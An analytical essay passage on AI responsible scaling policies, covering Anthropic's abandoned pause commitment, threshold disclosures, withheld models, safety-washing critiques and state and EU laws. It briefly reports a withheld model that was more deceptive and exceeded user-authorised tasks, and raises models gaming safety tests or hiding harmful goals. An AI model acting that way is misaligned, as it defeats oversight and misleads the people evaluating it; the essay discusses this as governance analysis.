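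Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected much of the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The best-known item is a 2023 comment by Hubinger, who was replying to a complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger called the complaint lazy, quoted the commitment, and said the conditions were very clear. He also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force the company to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 the market probability was about 0%.

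Habryka's central argument is that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. If so, a pause at Anthropic always depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. He considers Anthropic's old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he also thinks that people who break a promise should be held accountable.

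Hubinger answers that he was describing the policy's text, which was clear, and never claimed that nobody could change it. He accepts that people should now have less faith in RSPs, because his case for them always depended on governments turning them into law.

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He wanted to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* stresses that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky had also discussed escape clauses openly, including in his 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky was consistent, but objects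 to what other Anthropic employees told him.

The two men mostly disagree about which statements count. On the formal text, Karnofsky has the better case from October 2024 onwards, when the wider escape clause appeared, but a weaker one for the first year, when the only exception was for an extreme emergency. He concedes that the original policy gave too strong an impression of unilateral commitments, and wishes it had not.

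Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, concedes more, writing that much of the first policy's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism, and includes himself. He also says that staff could already read early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions in March and May 2025, and both kept the commitment. The change wasn't final until the board approved the new policy, shortly before its release. But for about a year, outsiders were relying on a promise that people inside the company were openly considering abandoning.

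Anthropic benefited from the promise while it lasted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that the company and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and push for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepts that it played some role in recruitment. He disputes the last charge, saying Anthropic had aimed to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them.

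When a company writes its own rule, the main thing holding it to that rule is other people's anger if it breaks it. thezvi notes that Karnofsky counts this anger among the drawbacks of rigid commitments, and replies that the anger was how the commitments were enforced. Laws in California and New York partly replace it by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But that requirement is only as strict as the framework a company writes, and Anthropic's no longer includes a general commitment to pause.

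Yudkowsky said that, as far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised an expensive safety measure for later had gone back on its word when the time came. He made one exception for Demis Hassabis, who he said had turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. By his account, Google then broke its side of the deal. The generalisation is too sweeping to rest on memory alone, and Anthropic did pay for its ASL-3 protections. It fits the record better if it covers only measures that would require a company to give up its lead.

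### A threshold met in November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reached the point where the old promise might have mattered. While preparing to sell shares to the public, it had warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold.

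Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the outside group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. This is close to Anthropic's definition, but METR compared the company with itself a year earlier, when AI was already helping, while the policy compares progress with what would happen without significant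 help from AI. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks.

Under the old policy, crossing the higher research threshold could have meant a pause of years while Anthropic improved its security. But the old rules applied to particular models, so Anthropic might have had until its next model to comply, and it could also have used the escape clause. Under the new policy, it has to pursue its security research, keep and analyse detailed logs of its AI development, test its models' alignment and report what it finds. It has to delay development only in the two situations that depend on its rivals.

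Karnofsky can claim Anthropic's disclosure as a success. He had predicted that a company would more readily admit to dangerous capabilities once the admission no longer forced it to stop. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold when no released model had yet done so, though it could easily have waited. The policy may not deserve all the credit, because a company selling shares also has legal reasons to tell investors about serious risks. Pessimists see the same event as the clearest vindication of their distrust. A developer found that its AI was accelerating the creation of more powerful AI, which is among the most dangerous thresholds anyone has defined, but it had already removed the rule that would have required it to stop.

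### Models that companies have held back

Companies do sometimes cancel a release for safety reasons. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

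This is a better case for the defenders than the ASL-3 decision of 2025. OpenAI had a finished product and competitors who would benefit from a delay, but it decided against release after a safety evaluation, the kind of test that Hubinger had considered unreliable in 2023. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

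But OpenAI found the problem only after it had built the model, and the decision did not stop it from building another. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited two months at most for a newer model. A pessimist would also ask whether the newer model did better in the tests because OpenAI had made it more honest or because it had become better at recognising what the testers wanted, which is very hard to tell from outside the company.

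Anthropic has restricted access for longer to its Mythos models, which are skilled at exploiting software flaws. It has never offered them to the general public, releasing Fable 5 instead. In November it announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it said are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

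| Case | What the company held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole release | OpenAI released a newer model within about two months | Development of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Mythos models | General access to the version with fewer safeguards | Still restricted in December 2026 | Development of new Mythos models, and their use by Anthropic and approved organisations |

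The Mythos restrictions resemble what a conditional pause on release is supposed to achieve. Anthropic identified a dangerous capability, limited access to it, built safeguards, and then released a protected version to the public. That sequence is reasonable when the main danger is misuse by customers, as it was here. The restrictions cost Anthropic sales of its most capable product to most potential buyers.

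The same restrictions protect much less against a model with harmful goals of its own, because employees can still use it. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use.

Neither case depended on a published promise to pause. OpenAI cited its own standards for alignment, and Anthropic had already dropped its general commitment by the time it released Fable 5. Defenders of the new approach can reasonably say that companies can be cautious without rigid rules, though critics can answer that a company may stop being cautious whenever it chooses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe that building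 AI safely was impossible. He doesn't set a threshold or test for reaching that conclusion, or name an outside judge.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently did not expect a delayed release to ruin the company, which weakens the argument that a developer cannot survive exercising any caution on its own. Their reaction is little evidence of how a company would fare during a pause in training that might last for years, which the old policy could have required.

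## Whether scaling policies give cover to the race

Some critics think responsible scaling policies did harm even while companies were keeping their promises. They accuse supporters of "safety-washing", or using safety measures to make dangerous development look acceptable. They argue that the policies made advocates of a halt look extreme, persuaded governments to do less, and drew worried people into working for AI companies or trusting them. There is good evidence that supporters presented a halt as extreme. Nobody has shown that governments would have done more without the policies, and the effect on people's careers is probably real but hard to measure.

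### The accusation of lying

Leahy and Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* on 24 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's first policy. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed the development of more powerful general AI should already have stopped. They said these people thought a stop was infeasible, so they publicly supported something milder and kept quiet about their real view to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying and gave RSPs as the newest example. They argued that it was lying even if nobody said anything false, because it predictably misled others.

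They said that when they argued for a halt, people used the silence against them, telling them that they were a minority and that most of the field saw an acceptable way to continue scaling. They wanted safety organisations and safety staff at AI companies to say publicly that in a sane world progress would stop.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Leahy and Alfour replied that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. That would be dishonest only if they hid their preference for $20 in other settings. In the same way, a person can believe that a perfect society would pause and still think it makes more sense to campaign for RSPs in this one.

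The comparison is a good defence of people who are open about their first choice, but Leahy and Alfour were complaining about people who were not. It also holds only if the smaller step leaves the larger one available. A legislature can raise a $15 wage to $20 the following year, but pessimists think a society that continues scaling may not get another chance to stop.

Two of the most important supporters of RSPs soon said that, ideally, the world would pause. On the day the essay appeared, Christiano published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), which said that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately, and that a lasting, enforced global pause that covered hardware would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs. But he thought such a pause would be costly and politically difficult, and that the current risk was low enough for companies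 to continue if they had a good plan for detecting danger. He said he had never hidden his views. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, wrote the same month that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now.

Leahy and Alfour were right that leading supporters of RSPs would have preferred a pause in a better-coordinated world. They had less basis for calling this preference a secret, at least from late October onwards.

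They may also have overestimated how many people agreed with them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the people they criticised put the chance of everyone dying above 10% unless progress stopped. He thought well-designed RSPs could reduce the risk to less than 5% if a regulator required them. He added that pausing large training runs alone might do little good, because chips would keep improving and companies could catch up quickly afterwards. A useful pause might mean asking the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. Someone with views like these would not be hiding support for a simple halt. Another reader worried that the essay would encourage people to treat genuine disagreement as dishonesty.

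A more sympathetic reader offered first-hand evidence in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. The reader had spoken to a number of people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, and had the impression that many of them worried more about AI taking over but talked to officials about biological weapons because that concern was easier to defend. They also worried that inexperienced newcomers would discredit good proposals by presenting them badly, which put pressure on others to hold back too. The reader did not consider this lying, but thought it sad that people in a position to warn governments were choosing not to. At least one organisation, by contrast, wanted a new group to develop its own message.

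### Making a halt look extreme

Supporters of RSPs did present a halt as one end of a spectrum. The forum post *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* reproduces the group's original September 2023 text, which called RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground" between supporters of a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. Two days after Leahy and Alfour complained about this phrase, ARC Evals replaced it with a claim that RSPs had "broad appeal".

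Amodei went further when he explained Anthropic's policy on a podcast on 6 October 2023. He described two extremes, building and releasing AI as fast as possible and pausing or stopping. He had some sympathy for the fear behind pausing or stopping, but said "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either".

Greenblatt defended ARC Evals, arguing that something can be a middle ground without being the best option. Joe Collman, another commenter, answered that the wording still suggested a pause was not worth discussing, and that ARC Evals had given no argument for this. Greenblatt partly conceded, saying it would have been better to note that the conclusion was not obvious, though he didn't think the error was large. A different critic objected to treating compromise as a virtue in itself, arguing that nobody facing a murderer should negotiate over how many limbs to lose.

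Presenting a proposal as the reasonable middle makes both alternatives look unreasonable without refuting either. But the same companies may have helped the people they called extreme. The commenter 307th argued that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made the danger far more credible by acknowledging it, and that if Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia had been leading the field instead, their leaders might have called it science fiction. Another commenter replied that researchers began to worry because of what the models could do, and would have worried whoever built them.

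The two effects are compatible, because a company leader who warns of extinction and then calls a pause extreme makes the danger seem more credible but also makes a pause seem less reasonable. Leahy and Alfour's account of their own conversations is evidence that opponents of a halt used this framing, but nobody has measured how much support the halt lost as a result. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence still attracted about 134,000 signatures.

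### What governments heard

Politicians took up the idea quickly. By late October 2023, METR could point to a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary. Before its AI Safety Summit that autumn, the British government asked companies for policies on "responsible capability scaling", along with other safety measures. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* found most of the government's requests reasonable, apart from glaring omissions such as independent risk assessments. It judged that none of the companies' policies were close to adequate, although most companies were doing better than simply denying the main risks.

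A milder version of the safety-washing charge does not assume bad faith. One critic of Hubinger's 2023 post feared that policymakers would hear about an ideal policy but get a weak one. Supporters could describe named tests, clear stopping rules and proven safeguards, while the policies companies had actually written promised good security and left the hardest decisions for later. The critic was not convinced that anyone intended this, but wanted ARC Evals and Anthropic to tell governments that development might have to pause for decades and that officials should start building the means to pause it.

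Hubinger replied that he was openly describing a success story and had listed ways it could fail. He was happy that others were pushing for stronger measures. This is a fair defence of his post, but officials might still remember the success story without its conditions.

The name made that more likely. Another critic pointed out that a "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will continue, and suggested removing "scaling" from the title. Christiano agreed that "responsible scaling policy" might be the wrong name. He thought a very good RSP could cut risk perhaps tenfold, but that people could reasonably object to calling a company responsible if it still created a 1% risk of extinction.

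Governments have limited time for any subject, so a weak measure can displace a strong one even if nobody opposes the strong one. A critic of Karnofsky's 2023 essay thought this was happening in Britain, where the government wanted something substantial to show voters and could announce that it had acted if companies supplied a bland solution. Karnofsky had acknowledged this risk. He expected governments with strong public support for regulation to treat the companies' policies as a minimum. Without such support, he thought an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be a major benefit.

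The timing of RSPs fits the critics' suspicion. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that they appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation seemed to be roughly at their peak, which is when companies trying to head off regulation would have acted. But public alarm could have produced both the interest in regulation and the voluntary policies, without either weakening the other.

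Officials heard from critics of RSPs as well as supporters. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) told policymakers that voluntary commitments were an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction. They proposed measures including an international consortium to oversee advanced AI and a global cap on the computing power used in training.

Christiano would have had "significant reservations" about RSPs if he had expected them to make regulation harder, but he reported that people with more policy experience broadly expected them to help. In the discussions he had seen, the likely alternative to a voluntary policy was less action. Lawmakers in several places have since built on the companies' policies, as aviation regulators did with airlines' voluntary standards, a precedent Wildeford cites in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. This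 counts against the claim that RSPs prevented regulation altogether, but those lawmakers might have written stricter rules if they had started from something else. The most direct evidence that RSPs weakened regulation would be an official who dropped a stricter measure and gave the companies' policies as the reason, but the critics in this debate have not named one.

### Where people and money went

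The argument about careers revived when Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026. Habryka wrote that about three years earlier, people in AI safety had faced a choice between lobbying for an immediate slowdown and seeking conditional commitments. Under the second approach, organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would develop tests, and people inside companies and governments would write rules based on the results. He estimated that this kind of plan took up around 60% of the field's talent and funding, and considered it a huge waste.

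METR's founder, Beth Barnes, disputed METR's part in this. She wrote that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter listed 14 staff members with earlier ties to the field, including researchers, grantmakers and former fellows. Barnes conceded that she had overstated her claim, but argued that few of the 14 had held full-time technical safety jobs. By contrast, she named 30 people at Anthropic who she believed had done such work elsewhere, though she expected to be wrong about a couple.

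Barnes's comparison is a better defense of METR than of RSPs. If RSPs drew people away from other safety work, most of them may have gone to Anthropic, which wrote the first RSP. One commenter agreed with Barnes about METR but thought Anthropic had done massive damage to the supply of technical safety researchers elsewhere.

Karnofsky objected to the 60% figure on different grounds. He said that work on evaluations began before anyone proposed tying them to commitments, and had almost always attracted more resources. Evaluations can also inform governments and the public without triggering a pause, and he thought most people in AI safety worked on neither evaluations nor commitments. Habryka replied that evaluations became fashionable at about the same time as RSPs, and that the case for the policies had been central when people were deciding whether to join METR or Apollo Research.

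Much of the disagreement is about which people to count. Habryka estimated that almost half of the field's safety talent works at Anthropic, and believed the company organised most of its safety work around the RSP in 2024 and 2025. If everyone at Anthropic counts, the total reaches 60% once about a fifth of the people elsewhere are included. If nobody at Anthropic counts, the total cannot exceed about 50%, even if everyone else was working on evaluations and commitments. Karnofsky accepted that the RSP had given a lot of safety work an organising framework, but did not think the work would have been pointless without it. A researcher who would have studied jailbreaks anyway has not been diverted. Habryka's argument depends on how many people changed jobs because of the policies, and nobody in the exchange offered a count.

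The evidence on trust has a similar gap. When a critic wrote that many people had based career decisions on the promise to pause, Karnofsky asked for specific cases. He thought the claim was probably partly true, but was surprised that people had given so few details of who had promised what and who had relied on it. He had mostly seen them quote Hubinger.

Habryka describes a pattern in his conversations with people he does not name. They told him that it was important for America to beat China to powerful AI. He answered that China would steal the models. They replied that Anthropic had committed to security against such theft and would not have done so if it were impossible. Habryka considered that level of security unachievable without drastic measures, and he thinks the promise led people into substantial strategic mistakes. But someone who had often discussed the same level of security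 with funders and policy researchers could not remember anyone mentioning Anthropic's RSP.

One participant in the Astra fellowship, an AI safety research programme, wrote after the 2026 change that almost none of the fellows had expected Anthropic to pause except in narrow circumstances. Many were nonetheless more nervous about working there, because the change had lowered their trust in the company's decisions. Drake Thomas had already accepted that the promise played some role in recruitment. The promise probably attracted people, but they also had other reasons to join, such as pay and access to the best models. A survey could ask Anthropic's early recruits what they had believed about the promise and what other offers they had, to establish how much it mattered.

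### The race to the top

Amodei's defence is that a safety-minded company at the frontier makes its rivals safer, which he calls the "race to the top". Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media. Other companies can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

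If this works, it reverses the argument about talent. A researcher who joins Anthropic because of its safety policy does some good there and also gives a competitor a reason to improve. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

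Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered on 2 December that Anthropic is running two races at once, and that by competing to build superintelligence it also encourages others to compete harder to build it. He thinks this is a poor trade, because Anthropic's standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate" and because a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that an example set from second place would work, though less powerfully.

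Mowshowitz likes the effect on hiring but suspects the signal is partly false. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them. Rivals would then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. He still expects good results in most cases, because this mistake could lead rivals to improve their own safety.

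The spread of RSPs is mixed evidence for Amodei's view. Eleven other companies now have such a policy, but many adopted theirs after governments had asked for one. Zach Stein-Perlman found that only half of the companies that had promised a policy by the Paris summit in February 2025 published one in time, and he called all of those policies vague and weak. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies. He now expects companies with committed employees to do good work in the spirit of a policy, and rivals to match the parts that outsiders can see.

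Loopholes may spread in the same way. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added escape clauses within about six months of Anthropic widening its own. They may not have copied Anthropic, since METR had already suggested such clauses to the whole industry. But if Amodei is right that rivals watch the leader closely, they will also notice when it relaxes its rules.

Embedded evaluators are a more promising case. Anthropic committed to them on its own, and OpenAI has since agreed to host some. Giving outsiders access to training is a bigger commitment than publishing a document. But Amodei notes that a White House accord also encouraged similar steps across the industry, so it is hard to separate the influence of Anthropic's example from that of political pressure.

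Better evidence could show which of the two races has the larger effect.

| What to observe | Sign that good practice is spreading | Sign that Anthropic is mainly speeding up the race |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who turn down a rival | They give safety as the reason in anonymous surveys, and the rival then changes its practice | They mention safety only when applying to Anthropic |
| Practices that rivals adopt | Costly ones, before any government asks | Cheap or visible ones, or only those that governments request |
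| Rivals' plans after Anthropic releases a stronger model | Spending and release dates stay the same | Rivals spend more or release sooner |
| Rivals' response when Anthropic holds back a model | They hold back similar models | They release theirs and take the customers |

The companies already have most of this information in their hiring records and planning documents, and embedded evaluators could ask to see it. Outsiders can watch for the last item themselves. Anthropic has currently paused releases of new advanced models, and its rivals can follow its example or take advantage of the delay. If they follow, Amodei will have his best evidence yet that leading companies can lead others to be more cautious. Pessimists would still ask whether the training of stronger models had slowed at all.

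## Whether a conditional pause is the only halt politics allows

Someone could accept most of these objections and still defend conditional pauses, because governments and companies may refuse anything stronger. This is the defenders' central claim, and they have a good case for 2023, when some companies promised to stop under certain conditions and none agreed to stop outright. But conditional pauses must also be politically workable themselves. By December 2026, the best-known company promise was gone, and the American laws built on such promises let companies write their own conditions.

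### From promise to law

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger set out one way things could go well, though he did not necessarily expect it to happen:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet targets for safety and security.
2. Governments turn these promises into binding rules for every developer.
3. Researchers learn to check a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden harmful goals.
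4. Governments require developers to pass this check before they build any model that might be capable of takeover.
5. Companies either pass or stop. A company that cannot pass has a strong reason to move its researchers from building models to understanding them.

If nobody can pass, the last step is a halt. Nobody would have to win a vote to stop AI when it was most profitable, because the rule would already be law.

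Hubinger thought a conditional pause was politically feasible because companies and governments give up future gains more readily than present ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would cost a company $10 billion. If it has to stop today, it loses the full amount. If it only has to promise to stop at a threshold it thinks it has a 20% chance of reaching in three years, the expected cost is $2 billion, or about $1.5 billion today at a 10% discount rate. People who doubt that current methods will ever produce dangerous AI can support the promise too, since they expect it to cost nothing. Hubinger added that developers could keep publishing models openly below the threshold.

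A company might break the promise because of the same arithmetic. Once its model crosses the threshold, stopping costs the full $10 billion again. Hubinger's plan therefore needs governments to act before companies reach the threshold.

He expected that they would because governments are good at forcing a reckless 20% of an industry to follow rules that the other 80% have already accepted. He also argued that early successes make later ones easier. Political scientists who study American presidents have found that passing a law tends to increase a president's influence rather than use it up. A few company policies with openly acknowledged gaps could provide the first successes. He thought calls for a pause gave officials nothing specific to enact, and he claimed that nobody actually liked the six-month proposal.

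Hubinger was very worried that the plan could fail at any step, so he wanted campaigners to press companies to adopt responsible scaling policies and governments to make them compulsory.

### Agreement among people who disagree

Karnofsky's argument is harder for pessimists to dismiss because he shared much of their alarm. In October 2023 he estimated that if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon, on roughly their existing course, the risk of a world run by misaligned AI would be between 10% and 90%. He thought even decades might not be enough time to prepare.

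If everyone had agreed with him, governments would have enforced a global pause on making general AI more capable, building more hardware for large training runs, and research that makes training more efficient. The pause would have ended once it was clear how to advance some distance with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resumed before developers went beyond that point. He thought this cycle might reasonably last for decades.

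But most people disagreed with him. Some thought the danger was distant or ridiculous. Others thought it was real but expected researchers to solve the problems in time, partly by studying stronger models. A third group thought the risk was small and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. None of these people would support stopping now, but all of them could agree that a company should stop if its model became dangerous and its protections were not ready. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to get people to accept that a pause might be necessary. They could argue about the conditions later, and agreeing on one would not commit anyone to rejecting others.

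He also feared that a campaign for a full pause would produce a bad partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A law full of loopholes might restrain only the developers who were already careful. Or governments might ban large training runs and nothing else. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year during a three-year ban on large runs, developers could increase effective compute 27-fold when it ended, without any new chips. That is more than four times the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. Research would probably slow without large runs to learn from, so the real jump might be smaller.

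But Karnofsky did not oppose every imperfect pause. He thought a US law against training runs larger than the biggest at the time would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no limits on hardware, because it would signal to the world that the danger was serious. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either view. So he mainly objected to a pause without lasting political support.

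Christiano was equally clear that company policies were not enough. He expected that some developers would not adopt them and that nobody would properly supervise those that did, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He supported the policies because they would show regulators what was practical and give critics something specific to criticize. A pause in the West alone might drive development to countries with laxer rules. But he thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be requiring stronger protections before anyone trained a larger model, even though this would often mean a temporary stop.

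In a forum debate the same year, one defender argued that a conditional pause becomes more attractive if dangerous AI is close, because such a pause is far easier to enact quickly. The defender proposed stopping once a model could pass 10 of the 12 tasks that ARC Evals used to test for autonomous replication, and thought there was a negligible chance that a model could escape or deceive its testers before then. The other participant was less sure, and asked why a test with a proper margin for error had not triggered already. A distant threshold wins more support partly because it leaves a smaller margin than an immediate pause, which has the largest one still possible.

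### Whether experts can change what is feasible

Pessimists reply that political feasibility can change, and that experts reduce it whenever they call a halt unrealistic. After Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, one critic told Karnofsky that the company was treating political will as something it could not influence. The critic argued that Amodei would create some of the missing will by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

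If 100 experts privately favour a halt, but each will say so only after 30 others have, nobody speaks, and each correctly observes that nobody publicly supports one. If 30 of them spoke anyway, the other 70 would follow. Leahy and Alfour believed that AI safety was in roughly this position in 2023. The argument fails if, as Greenblatt suspected, few experts privately favour a halt. It also leaves mostly open how a government would respond once the experts had spoken.

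Events in autumn 2026 partly tested whether a full halt is politically possible. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of the companies building the most capable AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Amodei had dismissed a pause as extreme in 2023, so the range of respectable opinion had moved a long way in three years. But support from experts and executives did not persuade President Donald Trump, the official whose agreement mattered most. He opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage.

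Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that she often meets sophisticated people who worry a great deal about regulating AI too much or in the wrong way. She compares them to someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks the stakes of over-regulation are "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation, and that badly designed rules will mostly slow AI down by accident. She also considers it unlikely that a society that stopped developing AI would take an extremely long time to restart.

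How far this is right depends on the size of the risk. Roughly 56 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, each year of unnecessary delay would lead to 28 million deaths that AI could have prevented. The table shows how long a halt could last before it caused more deaths than it was expected to prevent, counting only people alive today.

| Reduction in the risk of human extinction | Expected lives saved | Longest halt that breaks even |
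|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 800 million | About 29 years |
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | About 3 years |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | About 3 months |

Grace is clearly right for anyone who thinks a halt would remove several percentage points of risk, and more so if future generations count. Someone who thinks it would remove only a tenth of a point can reasonably fear stopping for too long. A commenter on Karnofsky's 2023 essay was also less confident than Grace about restarting, and guessed that AI would end up like nuclear power, where a determined minority of opponents could keep the rules unfavourable indefinitely.

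Grace's argument also addresses only part of Karnofsky's. He feared partial pauses that would make AI more dangerous, by giving the lead to careless developers or setting up a sudden jump. Those would be accidental under-regulation, which she would also want to avoid.

### Laws built on company frameworks

Hubinger's second step has partly happened. In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking a promise to pause that is still in its framework, but not for removing the promise first.

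New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to have a safety framework and follow it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's disclosure rules.

The European Union has gone further. Companies can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing commits them to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. When Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that no government had come close to requiring companies to pause under certain circumstances, a commenter asked whether the code did exactly that, and added that every major developer had said it would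 comply. Meta, however, had publicly refused to sign in July 2025.

The commenter has a point about the text, but a company that signs the code still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, using much the same method as in its own scaling policy. The rule therefore has the gap that Campos identified in 2023. Regulators can challenge the company's reasoning, and the AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. That could cost a developer a great deal of money, but it would not prevent an American company from training and using the next model in the United States.

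| Law or code | What it requires | Whether it can force a pause |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Only if the company's framework promises one, and the company may rewrite it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Have a safety framework and follow it | Much the same as in California |
| EU code of practice | Proceed only if the company determines that the risks are acceptable | In principle, but the company sets the standard, and the Commission's power to withdraw a model covers only the European market |

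The commenter also asked Karnofsky what kind of law would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitments. Such a law would have to make the government set the threshold and the safety standard, and none of the three does that.

The US order suspending Fable 5, the clearest recent case of a government stopping a model, did not rely on these laws. It shows that a government that is worried enough can act quickly, without first spending years agreeing on thresholds. But the order applied to a finished model, and Anthropic went on to build Fable 5.2.

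### What the public supports

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is the largest public appeal for anything like a halt. It has roughly 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the six-month letter received, and its signatories range from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Such broad support counts against Karnofsky's view that only a conditional proposal could unite people who disagree about so much else.

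But the statement is weaker than a call for a halt. A signatory supports banning superintelligence but could still be happy for companies to release somewhat better models every few months. Since nobody has built superintelligence yet, a ban would not take away anything people already have. Hubinger gave the same reason for expecting scaling policies to be popular. The signatories also chose themselves, so their number is not a measure of public opinion as a whole.

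Opinion polls are better for that. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives similar results from seven months earlier, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* covers regulation.

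| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Pew | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
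| Annenberg | 1,330 US adults, February–March 2026 | Whether government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |

Majorities in both parties share the concern. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults consider keeping AI under human control a highly important aim for AI policy, while fewer than half say the same of competition with China. Most voters therefore don't put Trump's objection to slowing down first. They may not know whom to support instead, since 39% trust neither party to handle AI well.

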